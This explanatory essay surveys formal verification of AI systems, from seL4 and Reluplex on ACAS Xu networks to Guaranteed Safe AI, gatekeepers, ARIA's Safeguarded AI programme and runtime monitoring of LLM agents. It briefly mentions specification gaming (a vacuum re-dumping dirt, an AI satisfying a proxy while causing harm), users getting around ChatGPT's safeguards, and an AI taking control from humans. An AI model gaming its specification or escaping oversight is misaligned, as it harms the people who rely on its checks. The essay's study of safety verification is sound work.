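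Their main evidence came from ordinary software. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, had checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers could run AI systems on software like this and verify the systems' designs too. They thought this would be easier if a system consisted of separate modules, such as one that predicts events and another that chooses actions, because proofs about the modules might then combine into a proof about the whole.

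They also named several obstacles. An ordinary program runs on a machine whose behaviour is known, but a robot acts in surroundings that its designers know only partly. If the system learns, the available statistical guarantees need impractically large samples. If it rewrites itself, Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle, because a powerful formal system can't straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable.

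Russell and colleagues wrote that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ". Such a theorem can be correct even if the system does harm, because φ may be false in reality or ψ may leave out something people care about. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again, and it would still pass verification. They concluded that "it is not possible to verify the specification", because there is no separate formal definition of desirable behaviour to compare it with.

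Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, listed five challenges:

- modelling the environment
- writing the specification
- modelling a system that learns
- building fast enough tools for training, testing and verification
- designing systems so that they are correct from the start

Network size mattered mostly for the third and fourth. In a 2017 revision, Seshia and colleagues said that a network with thousands of parameters was hard to model even after training had stopped.

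Their examples came from self-driving cars. In rush-hour traffic, engineers may not be able to list everything that matters, let alone model it. The usual solution is a cautious model that allows more behaviour than can occur, but this may produce too many false alarms to be useful. For instance, if the model allows every nearby car to swerve at any moment, no way of driving through a city is provably safe.

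Seshia and colleagues called it hard, and perhaps impossible, to write a specification for some AI components, such as one that distinguishes people from other objects. They suggested specifying the whole car's behavior instead, since a rule such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state without referring to the recognition network. They still doubted that engineers could prove a self-driving car correct in advance, so the car would also have to check its assumptions while driving and hand control to a simpler, verified backup when necessary.

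### How machine learning researchers received the tools

A few months after Reluplex was released, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) discussed it in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Both had studied how attackers mislead neural networks. They agreed that security requires verification, but wrote that "so far we only know how to test." Finding n inputs that cause failures shows that at least n exist, but a defender wants an upper limit on the number.

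Goodfellow and Papernot described robustness verification as "in its infancy". The method of Huang and colleagues worked on large image classifiers, but it relied on assumptions, such as that only some of the neurons matter for each input, and an attacker could exploit the others. They credited Reluplex with handling much larger networks than Pulina and Tacchella's verifier, but did not say how much smaller those networks were than the ones in use.

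Goodfellow and Papernot mainly criticized the choice of inputs. A local robustness proof starts from a chosen input, but nobody can list all the inputs a classifier will meet. The neighbourhoods were also small and somewhat arbitrary. A handwritten 3 shifted two pixels to the side is still a 3, but many pixels change from black to white, which puts the new image far outside the usual perturbation bound. They concluded that researchers first have to define the legal inputs, meaning all those the network should classify correctly.

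This criticism applies better to the image classifiers than to ACAS Xu, where most of the proofs covered whole ranges of flight conditions. Goodfellow and Papernot did not mention those proofs.

They also considered the more pessimistic possibility that no classifier can be both accurate and fully robust. In that case, even a perfect verifier would mostly find counterexamples. Papernot nevertheless continued to support the research and, in a 2018 talk, described verification and admission control as a prerequisite for fail-safe defaults (Papernot, 2018). Under this security principle, a system refuses a request unless it has a reason to allow it.

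### Too small, or nothing to prove?

Most networks in use were too large for these tools, and most tasks had no complete specification. Faster tools solve only the first problem. In the paper that introduced Planet, Ehlers accepted that digit recognition has no complete specification and proposed checking "safety cases" instead. These are sets of conditions under which the right output is clear, and local robustness is one example. For a self-driving car, engineers could define an abstract model of what obstacles look like and check that the network detects every obstacle that fits it. Ehlers acknowledged that this falls short of the traditional aim of proving correct behaviour in all cases, but called that aim unrealistic without a complete specification.

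The slides *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy* state the objection more strongly, arguing that people wouldn't need machine learning if they knew precisely what a model should do. ACAS Xu is an exception because its designers already had a lookup table of the desired scores and used machine learning only to compress it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but can't do the same for how they recognise their own mother. Many of the tasks people use neural networks for are more like recognising one's mother than steering a rocket.

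### Would a faster verifier have helped?

ACAS Xu is a good test because it had small networks and a usable specification. Size was an obstacle for this system, since a much faster verifier could have settled the five queries on which Reluplex ran out of time. It could also have checked global robustness, and perhaps compared the networks with the lookup table over the whole range of inputs.

But writing the specification was not easy even here. Reluplex's counterexamples showed that Property 2 was too strict. A faster verifier would expose such mistakes sooner, but someone would still have to draft the property and judge the counterexamples. The network's agreement with the table also would not prove that aircraft never collide, because that also depends on how they move and respond to the advisories.

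A faster verifier would achieve less for handwritten digits. If it could answer any query instantly, it could find the exact largest perturbation bound for each of MNIST's 10,000 test images, but those bounds would not cover a 3 written in a style unlike any of those images.

Verifiers that can handle larger networks can also help with specifications, because they can analyse a network together with a model of its inputs. The competition benchmark with image generators does this. The property can refer to the five numbers from which the generator makes the picture, so nobody has to define in pixels what a vehicle looks like. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so the user has to judge how well those represent real ones.

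### Proof at the level of the whole system

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Reluplex co-creator Clark Barrett, proposed a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing can't give enough confidence in powerful AI. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Their design has three parts:

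- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

Reluplex needed no world model because the properties it checked concerned only a network's inputs and outputs. But whether an output causes harm depends on what happens after the network produces it. For example, a steering command that is safe on an empty road may be fatal on a crowded one.

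This approach can avoid the size limit because the verifier can check an AI's output without analysing the network that produced it. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C to Rust, and the verifier has to prove that the two programs behave the same way. The language model could have a trillion parameters without making this proof any harder. If the proof fails, the user rejects the translation. The method works best when the specification is simple, as it is here, although Dalrymple and colleagues note that even equivalence between programs can be complicated to define.

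Other specifications are much harder. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, depends on many facts about the world and the person who receives it. Developers could require only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a simpler measure that normally correlates with harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI optimizing for such a measure may satisfy it and still cause harm. Their scale for specifications runs from 0, for no specification, to 7, for one that captures everything humans might want in every situation. The ACAS Xu properties would fit level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties.

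### Can anyone build the world model?

A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for n steps according to the model. The AI is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

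If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. To guarantee 99% for a full year, ε would have to be about three in ten billion. The true probabilities may be higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm, but a long guarantee still requires a very accurate model.

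They also argue that an AI could take control from humans only if it could plan reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such planning should be predictable enough to model accurately. This is probably their best answer, but it doesn't show that humans could understand or check the model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may trade off, especially in models of human behaviour. They suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This brings back the problem Seshia and colleagues described, because a model that allows too much may leave the verifier unable to prove anything.

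The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, raises both the size and modelling objections. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle, and proofs that ignore rounding may not apply to it. The speaker says that adding a world model has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather have researchers study specific threats directly.

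One of the speaker's examples is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove a sequence safe for humans before making it. That would take far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example, but they also suggest a more modest one, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a fixed list doesn't require a model of the human body, but it would miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

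Defenders of the approach answer the modelling objection by saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn models suited to formal analysis, measure how far these differ from reality, and correct them as they go. Earlier work has achieved parts of this, but the paper presents the complete system as a goal. The Singapore Consensus also lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area, and says they "remain challenging to construct".

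Two papers from 2026 describe limits that more computing power would not remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that a sound verifier with fixed rules can't certify some cases because they contain too much information for those rules. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* states its result in the title. Neither limit can apply to the narrower queries that Reluplex and Planet answer, since complete methods exist for those. The theorems also don't rule out proofs about particular systems, and a developer needs only one useful program that comes with a proof.

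### Letting AI write the proofs

Tegmark puts more weight on the difference between finding a proof and checking it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he says that a program of about 300 lines can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. He and his colleagues asked AI systems to prove that existing programs met their specifications, and the success rate had reached 68% by the year before the talk.

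Better AI provers reduce the work of verification, but some true properties of ReLU networks probably have no short proof for them to find.

Tegmark proposes replacing the network with an ordinary program. *Provably Safe AI* describes a tool that extracts the method a trained network has learned and expresses it as Python code. In a simple demonstration with a network that had learned to add, researchers proved that the extracted program adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds. However, recognising a face, unlike addition, has no exact specification. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also doubts that ordinary programs can compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best.

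*Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could require formal arguments about the internals of high-risk AI systems. Developers would first have to find a statement that would be evidence of safety if true, and then prove it. Better provers help mainly with the second step. The paper notes that the most advanced systems at the time had few formal guarantees.

### A change of direction in 2025 and 2026

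The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build consensus that such AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration. He has since become a technical adviser to the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment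 with Awakening*, he called himself "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" but said he had turned to an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true.

Ammann, the programme's new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million from training AI models to building proof tools, and makes cybersecurity the first application. The stated reasons for the change are faster AI progress and a lower chance that international agreement on gatekeepers will come in time, not the size of neural networks.

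Cybersecurity suits formal proof because software is specified more exactly than most physical or social systems. Verified components such as seL4 had already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The work of writing proofs by hand had kept such projects small, and Ammann expects AI to reduce it.

Network size still matters when a network controls something directly. Ammann writes that a direct proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may be impractical, and suggests "neural certificates" instead. For stability, a certificate can be a function that measures how far the grid is from its target state. If its value falls at every step until the grid reaches the target, the grid is stable. An AI can learn a suitable function, and a smaller program checks it. The checker has to show that the value falls from every possible state. If the controller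 and the function are both neural networks, this is a query about a continuous set of inputs, like those given to Reluplex, so unstable ReLUs can make it slow too.

Ammann also says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is funding tools for finding hidden assumptions and surprising cases, and research on who should decide which risks are acceptable. The programme still depends partly on the reliability of the AI that helps with this work, which Ammann lists as an open question.

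AI does not yet write specifications reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI systems translate ordinary language into formal rules, the results usually have valid syntax but often the wrong meaning. For example, "Get approval before making a payment" might become a rule that accepts approval at any time, even after the payment. A verifier could then correctly prove that an agent follows the rule, which would give the user a false sense of safety.

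The survey also found that monitoring agents while they run was the only approach already in commercial use, but it gives guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably result in agents completing the task safely. No method in the survey was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and able to keep the agent useful.
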